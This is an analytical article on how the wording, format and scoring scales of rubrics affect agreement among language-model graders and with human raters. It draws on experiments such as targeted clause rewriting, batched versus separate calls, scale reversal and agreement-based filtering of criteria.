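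Language models are not very good at spotting these faults by reading a rubric. Aich and colleagues planted eight of the nine types, one type at a time, in 60 rubrics written by experts. When asked to name the fault or say that there was none, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 57% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed ungrounded verification in all 60 cases. A simple classifier reached 75% using 17 measurements of each rubric, but it had an unfair advantage because these measured changes from the undamaged version, which Opus was not given. The experiment did not measure how far graders diverge when they use these rubrics, but it suggests that an editor model needs some evidence of where the trouble is.

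The type of criterion only weakly predicts how often graders disagree. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, two graders disagreed on 21.5% of 2,793 verdicts. The rate was 27.9% for criteria that require critical analysis and 19.8% for those that require a comparison. Three-quarters of the disagreements went in the same direction, so much of the disagreement may have come from one grader being stricter than the other.

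In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier that saw only the text of a criterion, and never the answer, predicted the grader's verdict better than chance. The wording may sway graders, or some criteria may simply be easy to meet and recognizable as easy from their text. Testing whether wording causes disagreement requires changing the wording and grading the same items again.

### A test with a control group

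Han and Kim did this with a panel of five graders: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. They used three datasets that already had human ratings. In SummEval, three experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In the HealthBench data, physicians judged whether answers in medical conversations met particular criteria. In USR Topical-Chat, annotators rated chatbot replies on six qualities, such as whether a reply was natural or engaging.

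An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, first split the SummEval rubric into 14 clauses and the USR rubric into 27. HealthBench's 34 existing types of criterion served as its clauses. The five graders then marked each clause as pass, fail or not applicable on a fifth of the data and gave short reasons. A clause's disagreement rate is the share of grader pairs whose verdicts differ. Five graders make ten pairs, so if three pass an item and two fail it, six of the ten pairs differ, which is the maximum when every grader chooses pass or fail.

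Han and Kim selected the clauses with the highest rates, up to half of the clauses for each rated quality and never more than five. The editor saw each selected clause with the items the panel had disagreed on and the graders' reasons, then rewrote the clause once. If the panel had unanimously passed some items and unanimously failed others, up to two pairs of one passed and one failed item went into the rubric as examples. The panel then scored the other four-fifths of the data. Han and Kim used human ratings only in the final comparison.

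If agreement rises after the rewrite, the cause might be the rubric's added length, its examples or its editing by a capable model, regardless of which clauses were edited. Han and Kim point to earlier evidence that almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise agreement. They therefore had the same editor, with the same instructions and rule for examples, rewrite an equal number of clauses drawn at random from the unselected ones. Each version of the rubrics had 23 edited clauses. If editing alone were responsible, agreement would improve about as much with the control version.

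Han and Kim chose their main comparisons before scoring the evaluation data. A change in alpha would count as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table gives the changes, with intervals in brackets. Human agreement is the match between the panel's combined score and the human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's rho for USR and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results, with 1 being a perfect match.

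| Dataset | Alpha, against the original rubric | Alpha, against the control edits | Human agreement, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

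On SummEval, rewriting the unclear criteria made the graders agree more, and it mattered which clauses the editor rewrote. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, just short of his lower threshold of 0.667. This means the ratio of observed to expected disagreement fell by about a sixth, from 0.42 to 0.35.

Neither HealthBench nor USR met the criterion for an effect. The gain of 0.027 on USR was too small, and it was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for nine comparisons. The control edits did nearly as well on USR, so targeting unclear criteria contributed little. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench was also no longer significant after the correction.

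### Which step did the work?

The rewritten rubrics change the originals' wording and also split them into lists of clauses. So Han and Kim also scored the data with the list alone, keeping the original wording, and with a version that the editor rewrote in one go without knowing where the graders disagreed.

| Version of the rubric | SummEval: alpha | Human (tau) | HealthBench: alpha | Human (F1) | USR: alpha | Human (rho) |
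|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| List of clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| List, contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| List, control clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |
| One-shot rewrite | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |

The list alone slightly lowered agreement between graders on SummEval. From that lower starting point, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.090, compared with 0.016 for rewriting the control clauses.

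The one-shot rewrite barely changed agreement. Alpha changed by −0.007 on SummEval, +0.015 on HealthBench and −0.012 on USR, and all three intervals include zero. This is consistent with Claude Opus 4.8's poor performance at diagnosing rubric problems. A model told only to make a rubric clearer has no information about which clauses the graders interpret differently.

The comparison is slightly confounded, however, because the one-shot rewrite had no examples, while 12 of the 23 clauses rewritten in the targeted version did. Examples alone can't explain the gain, since 16 of the 23 control clauses also had them. But an example may help more on a clause that graders dispute than on one they already understand, and the experiment can't separate the effect of better wording from that of well-placed examples. HealthBench was the only dataset in which none of the selected clauses had an example,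 so its edits changed only the wording, and agreement there did not rise.

### How much do the null results prove?

The HealthBench test had little chance of success. Han and Kim's procedure selected five of the 34 types of criterion, and these apply to only 120 of the 799 verdicts in the evaluation data, or 15%. To raise the overall alpha by 0.05, the edits would have had to remove about 8% of the graders' total disagreement. If the 120 verdicts accounted for 15% of that disagreement, the edits would have had to remove more than half of their share. The share was probably larger, since the panel had found these criteria contentious, but even if it was 30%, the edits would have had to remove over a quarter of it.

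On SummEval they removed a sixth. The same success rate on HealthBench would have raised alpha by 0.015 to 0.03, well short of the required 0.05. The interval for the comparison with the control edits runs up to 0.023, so the data do not rule out an effect of that size. The upper limit for the comparison with the original rubric is only 0.007, but that comparison also includes any harm from the list format.

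On SummEval, the interval for the change in tau, which measures agreement with human scores, runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so agreement could have fallen slightly or risen by even less. Han and Kim did not test for equivalence and warn against reading this result as evidence of no change. They compared the human scores with the combined scores of all five graders. Averaging already cancels many of the graders' individual quirks, so this measure would improve mainly if the graders' shared interpretation of the criteria moved closer to the experts'.

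On all three datasets, the panel agreed less with people after the editor rewrote the contested clauses than after it rewrote the control clauses. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and every interval includes zero, though the one for SummEval barely does. This experiment can't explain why agreement among graders and agreement with people might diverge.

Three of the five graders are Claude models, and so is the editor. Claude might write clauses that other Claude models tend to interpret the same way, and the gain on SummEval would then be weak evidence about mixed panels. Han and Kim's figures for smaller groups of graders are somewhat reassuring. The table shows the average weighted kappa between pairs of graders among the three Claude models and among the three small models from different providers (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite).

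| Dataset | Claude models: original | Rewritten | Small models: original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.707 | 0.757 | 0.578 | 0.654 |
| HealthBench | 0.410 | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.339 |
| USR | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.635 | 0.648 |

On SummEval, agreement rose by 0.076 among the small models and 0.050 among the Claude models, though both gains covered about the same share of the distance to perfect agreement (18% and 17%). If the Claude editor's rewrites were especially suited to Claude readers, the Claude models should have gained more. They did gain more on USR, and on HealthBench the small models agreed less after the rewrite. Repeating the experiment with an editor from another company would be more convincing than any of these comparisons.

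The editor also had only one attempt at each clause. An evaluator could rewrite a clause, check whether the graders still disagree, and try again, as people who write exam mark schemes do. The experiment didn't test this, so a second or third round might remove another sixth of the disagreement or none.

### The disagreement that survived

The Claude models agreed with one another more than the small models did on every dataset, both before and after the rewrite. This could be due to shared training or to size, since the Claude group contains the two largest models on the panel. Haiku belongs to both groups, which makes the comparison even less clear.

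Some of the remaining disagreement arises because graders score the same item differently from one run to the next. Han and Kim had part of the data scored three times. Under the original SummEval rubric, GPT-6 Luna gave different scores in 25% of the comparisons between two of its own runs, while Haiku, at a temperature of zero, did so in 2%. With clearer clauses, the rate fell from 25% to 21% for Luna and from 10% to 5% for Flash-Lite, but rose from 9% to 11% for Opus and from 6% to 9% for Sonnet. The increases suggest that confusing wording was not the only cause of the inconsistency.

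A mistake from the preliminary checks is more revealing than the averages. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does not ask the user for more information. Its text describes two kinds of request that count as a fail, then explains how to convert a pass or fail into a verdict of "met" or "not met". Han and Kim tried it on an invented conversation in which a user asks which desk to go to and has already supplied everything needed. The bad answer consisted only of questions. Haiku correctly explained that the answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then marked the criterion as met. Luna, with its reasoning switched off, also passed the answer, but it returned only a score, so the cause of its error is unknown.

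Haiku interpreted the answer and the requirement correctly but made an error when converting a double negative into an output. Han and Kim describe this as the kind of ambiguity their procedure should find, yet this criterion was not among the five it selected. A method that searches for disagreement has less evidence of a problem when graders make the same mistake, because they then agree with each other.

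Graders also make mistakes when a rubric's numbers run in an unexpected direction. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbers on a rubric's levels, leaving the descriptions unchanged, and then converting the scores back to the original scale. A grader that followed the descriptions should have given the same scores as before, apart from run-to-run variation. In all 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, the reversed rubric reproduced the original scores no better than rerunning the original rubric did, and every grader was affected to some degree. An evaluator can easily avoid this sort of error by phrasing criteria positively and giving the best answer the highest number.

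### Someone has to choose a reading

An editor that sees only the graders' reasons can discover that a clause has two readings, but it can't tell which one the human raters intended. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly points out that a model applying terms such as "objectivity" or "legitimate viewpoints" must settle on one interpretation, although political traditions define these terms differently. A rewrite can therefore commit the whole panel to the wrong reading. To avoid this, Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using the original annotation instructions or a small set of human labels to decide how to rewrite them.

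The choice is easier for someone with the authority to define the criterion. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level science problems, used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to check whether answers met requirements such as defining symbols and stating units. A requirement counts as met only if both graders pass it, so a disagreement counts as a failure. The graders disagreed about at least one requirement in 19 of 50 sampled answers.

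In one of those cases, a biology answer used the symbols S₁ and S₂ for two amounts of a substrate. One grader required a definition and a unit for each symbol, while the other accepted the answer's definition of a general symbol for the substrate. Su and colleagues rewrote the requirement to say that every symbol used in a calculation needs a stated meaning and unit, that a separate table of symbols is unnecessary, and that a general definition covers numbered versions only if the answer explains how they relate. Su and colleagues had written the criterion themselves, so no human rater could have held a different view of the "true" criterion.

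Su and colleagues did not recount the mismatches after the rewrite, but they reported overall pass rates. GPT-5.1 passed 68.7% of answers before the rewrite and 79.1% after it, while Gemini passed 88.0% before and 81.4% after. The gap shrank from 19.3 percentage points to 2.3, so the graders became much closer in strictness, but they could still have passed different answers. The pass rates are compatible with disagreement on 19.3% to 43.3% of verdicts before the rewrite and 2.3% to 39.5% after it. Disagreement probably fell, but the published figures cannot show by how much, and there was no control edit to compare with. The figures also concern only agreement between graders, not whether their verdicts were correct.

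An evaluator can also leave the criterion alone and tell the graders how to read it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed this idea from the rules judges use to interpret laws. They asked five open-weight models whether chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about wanting only humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%.

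He and colleagues then gave all five models the same interpretive strategy, for example to read the principle narrowly or to read it in light of its purpose. They tried twelve strategies on the five most contested principles and measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of graders giving each verdict and the sum runs over the verdicts. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For all five principles, giving no strategy produced the highest or nearly the highest disagreement. Almost any strategy helped with a principle about not making unsupported assumptions about the user. Only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

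Entropy doesn't correct for chance, so a strategy that made every grader more inclined to answer "complies" would lower it even if the graders were no better at telling one conversation from another. He and colleagues also developed an automatic method for rewriting principles and report that it made verdicts more consistent. The method uses one model, Qwen2.5-32B, to play twelve interpreters with different strategies. This is a clever way to look for alternative readings, but the interpreters are all the same model rather than twelve separate graders, and the exercise involves no human verdicts.

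### When more detail makes things worse

Clarifying a criterion is easily confused with expanding it. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a benchmark of long research reports written by AI systems, with 2,593 criteria, all written by experts. In one test, the criteria included short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy or study. In the other, a language model rewrote each criterion with added qualifiers and examples. The paper measured the grader's agreement with humans as macro F1. The baseline figures match those reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test appears to have used only that grader and doesn't measure agreement between graders.

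| Reports written by | No examples | With short examples | With the model's elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples helped a little. Elaborating the criteria made the results much worse, leaving Gemini not far above the roughly 0.5 that a grader would score by tossing a coin for each yes/no verdict. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the annotators had judged the reports by the original wording, a grader that applied an added requirement would have counted as wrong.

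By contrast, Han and Kim's one-shot rewrite changed human agreement by less than 0.01 on every dataset. They told their editor not to add new concepts, which may explain the difference, though the models and datasets also differed. An evaluator who wants a model to tidy up a rubric would do well to include the same instruction.

Other evidence on whether detail helps is mixed. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, used four language models to expand rubrics into full grading prompts, starting from a bare version, a detailed one or one with examples. The best prompt for judging an answer's structure came from a detailed rubric and reached a kappa of 0.548, while the best for judging how specific an answer was came from a bare rubric and reached 0.336. Each was the best of twelve prompts, so luck may have contributed to both results.

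In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues found that a detailed rubric barely improved an earlier grader's agreement with human ratings once the prompt named the criterion. They compared prompts of increasing detail on eight datasets with 34 quality criteria. The simplest prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, the next named the criterion, such as "logicality", and the fullest also defined it and described what each score meant. For GPT-4 Turbo, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the simplest prompt, 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric.

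Smaller models varied more. The full rubric raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3. Murugadoss and colleagues measured only agreement with humans, and current graders may follow instructions more closely than these did. Still, their results by dataset suggest that detail helps more when the criteria are less familiar. On SummEval, which uses familiar criteria such as fluency, the full rubric raised the average correlation only from 0.369 to 0.376. On two collections of short stories, it raised the correlation by about 0.06. The criteria there include surprise and empathy, and a grader is less likely to infer from the names alone what the raters meant.

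## Does it help to split, reformat or drop criteria?

Evaluators can also change how they present a rubric to the grader without changing its wording. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall score, such as an essay's quality from 1 to 6. With an analytic rubric, the grader gives a score for each criterion, such as organization or word choice. Evaluators using an analytic rubric can put all the criteria in one model call (batched scoring) or make a separate call for each.

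Separate calls cost more, but they guard against the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a text affects the scores for particular qualities. When a grader scores every criterion in one call, its low score for an essay's organization is still in its context when it scores word choice. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that the size of this effect varied widely among graders, with residual correlations between sub-scores from 0.15 to 0.49. Reducing the effect would not by itself bring a grader's scores closer to those of people or other graders.

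### One call or many?

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on essay scoring and instruction following. The graders were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old models.

The essays answer three questions from ASAP, the competition dataset that Sunkavalli also used. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a later project, ASAP++, had added human scores for four or five separate qualities. For instruction following, three experts had rated 250 model-written replies to 50 instructions. They gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it met each of the instruction's requirements.

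Huynh and colleagues tried three versions of the analytic rubrics: batched, separate and "edited". The edited version also uses separate calls, but adds three scored examples and, where available, background from the human raters' guidelines. The table shows the grader's agreement with human raters, measured by Kendall's tau between their scores on the same criteria. The essay figures are averages over each question's criteria.

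| Task | Grader | Batched | Separate | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay question 1 | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| | Llama | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Essay question 4 | GPT-4o | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| | Llama | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Essay question 6 | GPT-4o | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| | Llama | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| | Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

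Asking each question in a separate call usually works better than batching them. The difference is large on instruction following, where GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with batched ones. The graders strongly tended to answer yes to every question in batched calls, while their answers in separate calls were distributed more like the experts'.

The essay results are more mixed. With separate calls, Llama did significantly better on 11 of the 13 criteria and significantly worse on none, while GPT-4o did significantly better on six and significantly worse on four. Three of those four came first or second in the batch. Agreement tended to be higher near the start of the list, so a batched grader may do well on the first criterion and poorly on later ones.

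For GPT-4o, the edited rubric did significantly better than plain separate calls on all 13 essay criteria. Since both versions use separate calls, the gain must come from the examples, the background information or both, but the experiment can't show which. The improvement over batched scoring combines the effects of separate calls, examples and background information. For Llama, the edited rubric was significantly better than plain separate calls on two essay criteria and significantly worse on three. On instruction following, it made little difference to either grader. Huynh and colleagues point out that the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being graded, while the instruction-following examples came with different yes/no questions.

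Agreement among the human raters mattered more than any of these changes. When GPT-4o gave one overall score for instruction following, its tau with the experts' average was 0.792 on replies where all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 where two did, and 0.220 where all three differed. Part of that drop occurs because three different scores on a five-point scale must average between 2 and 4, so those replies have averages that are closer together and are harder to rank.

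### Splitting against a single overall score

People often split a broad judgement into parts because the parts may be easier to judge, but an evaluator who needs one overall score must then combine the results. The next table shows how well each method reproduced the humans' overall scores. "Split" means that Huynh and colleagues made separate calls and then combined their results.

| Task | GPT-4o: overall | Split | Split, edited | Llama: overall | Split | Split, edited |
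|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay question 1 | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.401 | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Essay question 4 | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Essay question 6 | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| Instruction following | 0.536 | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.470 | 0.421 | 0.424 |

Splitting the criteria did not reliably improve on asking for one score. The largest gain was 0.015, for GPT-4o on question 6, and the largest drop was 0.158, for GPT-4o on question 1.

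Much of the problem comes from how the criteria were combined. For essays, Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance, which ranks essay A above essay B only if A scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. If A gets 5, 5, 5 and 3 and B gets 2, 2, 2 and 4, the rule ranks neither above the other, although almost any teacher would prefer A. They chose this cautious rule because the overall and separate human scores cover different things. For example, the overall rubric for question 1 told raters to ignore spelling and grammar, while ASAP++ includes a score for "conventions". For instruction following, they used the share of yes answers, which gives a missed word limit the same weight as a missed topic.

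When Huynh and colleagues applied the same rules to the human raters' own criterion scores, agreement with the humans' overall scores was only 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681 on the three essay questions and about 0.53 on instruction following. A grader that copied every human criterion score would have done no better. Learning the weights from human overall scores, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their neural network, is a more promising way to combine criterion scores.

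Huynh and colleagues also suggest that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complex. On question 1, which has the most complicated rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of the five batched criteria than on the overall score. On questions 4 and 6, which have simpler rubrics, it usually agreed better on the overall score. Llama's results don't fit this explanation, because its agreement on question 1 was higher for the overall score (0.576) than for any single criterion, however the criteria were presented. The explanation is only a guess, since it rests on three essay questions and two graders.

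These results all measure agreement with humans, but the appendix also compares the two graders with each other and finds a similar pattern. On instruction following, the tau between GPT-4o and Llama was 0.193 with batched calls, 0.674 with separate calls and 0.752 when each gave one overall score. On the essays, separate calls brought the graders closer on eight of the 13 criteria, but the average barely rose, from 0.691 to 0.701. Han and Kim, who used a larger and newer panel, found that presenting a rubric as a list of clauses slightly lowered alpha on SummEval.

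Newer models also seem to cope better with batches. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-rated texts, with both separate and batched calls. They mainly wanted to know whether Jev, a much cheaper classifier, could replace such graders, so they compared each grader's accuracy with Jev's, using human labels as the reference. The difference was significant in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and 7 of 27 with batched calls. On all seven sets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with people under both kinds of call.

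Batching cut the cost by almost half for the OpenAI and Google graders and by about a fifth for DeepSeek's. That saving may be reason enough to batch if an evaluator only needs average accuracy, though many individual verdicts can change while the average stays the same.

### When criteria interfere with each other

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how many verdicts change. "Rubric interference" means that a grader's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. A grader free of it would satisfy

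M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

where M(c, R)[r] is its verdict on criterion r for conversation c when the prompt contains the set of criteria R, and R′ is any other set that includes r.

The paper compares a grader's verdict on a criterion shown alone with its verdict when given the full list. It also compares verdicts from a short list and a longer one, shuffles the order of the criteria, and adds irrelevant criteria from other conversations. The graders were four open-weight models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests compare each grader only with itself, so they don't measure whether graders agree with humans or with each other.

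On HealthBench, 88.7% of the verdicts from Qwen3-32B, the largest model, stayed the same when it graded the full list of criteria together instead of each one in a separate call. But only 36% of the chatbot replies kept all their verdicts, because small rates of change add up over a long checklist. With nine criteria and independent changes, we would expect 0.887⁹, or 34%, of replies to keep them all. Repeating the same prompt changed at most 2% of verdicts, so run-to-run variation explains little of the difference between the two formats.

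Scores moved more when the prompt contained more criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific answers scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

Interference can push scores for the same answer in opposite directions. When Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics one criterion at a time, it gave 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support. When it was shown three criteria together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support. On factual support, it wrote in the separate version that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation, and in the joint version that there was no factual evidence at all. Subtracting the same constant from both scores can't correct them, and averaging them hides the change because the average is 3 either way.

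The simplest remedy is to use separate calls. The paper also proposes a training method, SARA, that aims to keep the lower cost of batching:

1. The model scores a reply on the whole list, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A program cuts this text into segments, one per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model processes each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt, and computes how likely it would have been to write each word.
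4. Training moves the original model's word probabilities towards those of the copy.

A second, lighter part of the training preserves the verdict format. The training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.

SARA made most of the models much more consistent. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-8B gave identical scores in both modes for 59% of answers, up from 22%. Qwen3-32B improved on the two datasets with graded scores but not on HealthBench.

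Making whole-list verdicts more consistent with separate ones is only useful if the separate verdicts are better, which SARA assumes. The paper has no human labels to check this, but it compares the HealthBench verdicts with GPT-4.1's. Before training, Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it saw the whole list of criteria, but on only 72.9% when it saw one criterion at a time. After training, its whole-list agreement fell to 73.1%, so it had become more consistent partly by moving towards the verdicts that agreed less with the stronger grader. Qwen3-14B's whole-list agreement rose slightly, from 79.5% to 80.6%.

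Some criteria only make sense together. In a test in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash marked university chemistry answers using a separate call for each criterion. One question offered about two points for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy and about one point for a partial explanation. Across 32 answers, Gemini agreed with the teaching assistants 65.6% of the time on the criterion for a full explanation, but only 15.6% of the time on the one for a partial explanation.

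This is probably because the teaching assistants treated the two criteria as alternatives, so an answer with a full explanation did not also earn the point for a partial one. A grader that sees only the "partial" criterion lacks this information, and a full explanation does contain a partial one. Merging the two into a single criterion with three levels (none, partial and full) would show the grader that they are alternatives, and the evaluator could still use a separate call for each criterion.

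### Changing the numbers on the scale

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* showed with a reversal test that the numbers on the scale also affect scores. On a five-point scale, the test makes 1 the best score, then converts each score s back to the usual order as 6 − s.

The paper measures how much agreement the reversal costs beyond ordinary run-to-run variation:

deficit = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal run and a converted reversed run)

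A grader can be very repeatable and still be strongly influenced by the numbers on its scale. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B reproduced 98% of its own scores when nothing changed, but only 81% when the numbers were reversed, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped only four points, from 86% to 82%. Across seven graders and five benchmarks, the drop exceeded two points in 30 of 35 cases. The largest, 33 points, was Gemma's on a ten-point scale.

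The effect also varies by criterion. For six of the seven graders on SummEval, it was largest for coherence or relevance and smallest for consistency, which a grader can check by comparing the summary with its source. The paper suggests that criteria with something external to check against are more robust, but it acknowledges exceptions such as safety criteria, which are fairly explicit yet were among the most affected on another benchmark.

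Evaluators are unlikely to use a scale on which 1 means excellent, so the deficit overstates the error in ordinary use. It does show that the number itself influences a grader, whatever the scale defines it to mean, and this effect may differ between graders. Scoring each text in both directions and averaging the two scores raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though by no more than 0.04 in rank correlation. Some of this gain may not come from the reversal, because averaging any two runs reduces noise.

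*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores also change with the order and labels of the score levels in the prompt. It recommends listing the best level first, or using letters or Roman numerals instead of ordinary numbers. These changes are easy to try, and all the graders on a panel should at least receive the same layout.

Using fewer levels seems to have a much larger effect. Sharma and colleagues compared three-level grading, which allows partial credit, with yes/no grading for their research reports. Across three graders and three sets of reports, agreement with humans averaged 0.545 macro F1 with three levels and 0.730 with two. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

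However, this comparison overstates the advantage of the two-level scale. If the labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 on three levels and 0.50 on two, a difference of 17 points, close to the observed 18.5. Agreement rises from about 32% to 46% of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement, which is a real but much smaller improvement. The two-level scale also counts a half-met requirement as either fully met or unmet, so graders can agree on the label without agreeing on how good the report is.

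### Dropping the criteria that graders dispute

If graders can't agree on a criterion, an evaluator can remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this with a formula that needs no human labels. Several graders apply a criterion to a number of outputs, and the formula turns the number of unanimous verdicts into an estimate of how reliably graders agree on it:

q̂ = (1 + n_agree) / (2 + n_total)

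n_total is the number of outputs, and n_agree is the number on which all the graders gave the same verdict. The formula is the posterior mean of a Beta-Bernoulli model, which starts by treating every rate of agreement from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates on the verdicts. In effect, it adds two imaginary outputs, one with agreement and one without, so a criterion can't get a high estimate from very little evidence.

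In their strictest setting, Chen and colleagues kept only criteria with an estimate of at least 0.80. Suppose three graders apply a criterion to 15 outputs. If they agree unanimously on 13, the estimate is 14/17, or 0.82, and the criterion is kept. If they agree unanimously on only 12, the estimate falls to 13/17, or 0.76, and it is dropped. A criterion tried on only two outputs is also dropped, even if the graders are unanimous on both, because its estimate is 3/4, or 0.75.

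Keeping only criteria on which the graders never disagree would be far too strict. Suppose each of the three graders makes independent mistakes on 5% of verdicts about a perfectly clear yes/no criterion. They will be unanimous on any one output with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³, or 0.8575, and on all 15 outputs with probability 0.8575¹⁵, or about 10%. Requiring unanimity would therefore discard about 90% of good criteria. Under the same assumptions, the 0.80 threshold keeps about 64%, but it still discards more than a third because of random mistakes.

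The method needs at least three graders. With two, unanimity is the same as pairwise agreement, and Chen and colleagues saw no additional gain on their two-grader datasets.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human verdicts, filtering raised the kappa between the graders' majority vote and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The filter did not use the human labels, so the improvement isn't circular. On two sets of financial tasks, kappa rose from 0.851 to 0.971 and from 0.883 to 0.973, but the reference labels there also came from language models. Choosing the criteria on which models agree is bound to produce high agreement with a model's labels.

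In the legal result, the graders gave the same verdicts before and after, and only the set of criteria changed, so even that result doesn't mean the graders got better. If a rubric for legal memos has criteria for citing the right statute, stating the filing date and arguing persuasively, dropping the third may well raise agreement with lawyers, but the score then no longer covers persuasiveness.

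Agreement among graders also poorly predicted which legal criteria they and the humans would agree on. Across criteria, the correlation was 0.127, compared with 0.589 and 0.558 on the financial tasks. The filter may have removed a few very bad criteria and otherwise chosen almost at random. The graders also gave yes verdicts more often than people did, 56 to 63% of the time against 47%. A filter based on agreement can't detect leniency that all the graders share. Chen and colleagues describe consistent application as necessary but not sufficient for an expert to endorse a criterion.

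At the 0.80 threshold, the filter removed more than half of the criteria from both sets of financial tasks (338 of 624 from one and 114 of 195 from the other). How much this matters depends on what the removed criteria measured. *Autorubric*'s comparison of two graders on AI-written research reports gives some idea of which criteria are at risk of being removed. A requirement is included in every category that its wording matches.

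| Type of requirement | Verdicts | Graders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mentioning something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All requirements | 2,793 | 21.5% |

Apart from quantities, which had only 30 verdicts, the graders disagreed most about critical analysis, such as whether a report assesses the strengths and limits of a method. Critical analysis is arguably what readers most want from a research report, but filtering criteria by agreement would tend to drop a requirement to evaluate five methods and keep a requirement to list them.

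Removing every critical-analysis requirement would lower the disagreement rate only from 21.5% to 20.0%, because most of the disagreement is spread across ordinary requirements to mention or explain something. The removal would eliminate 143 of the 600 disagreements, but also 513 of the 2,793 verdicts.

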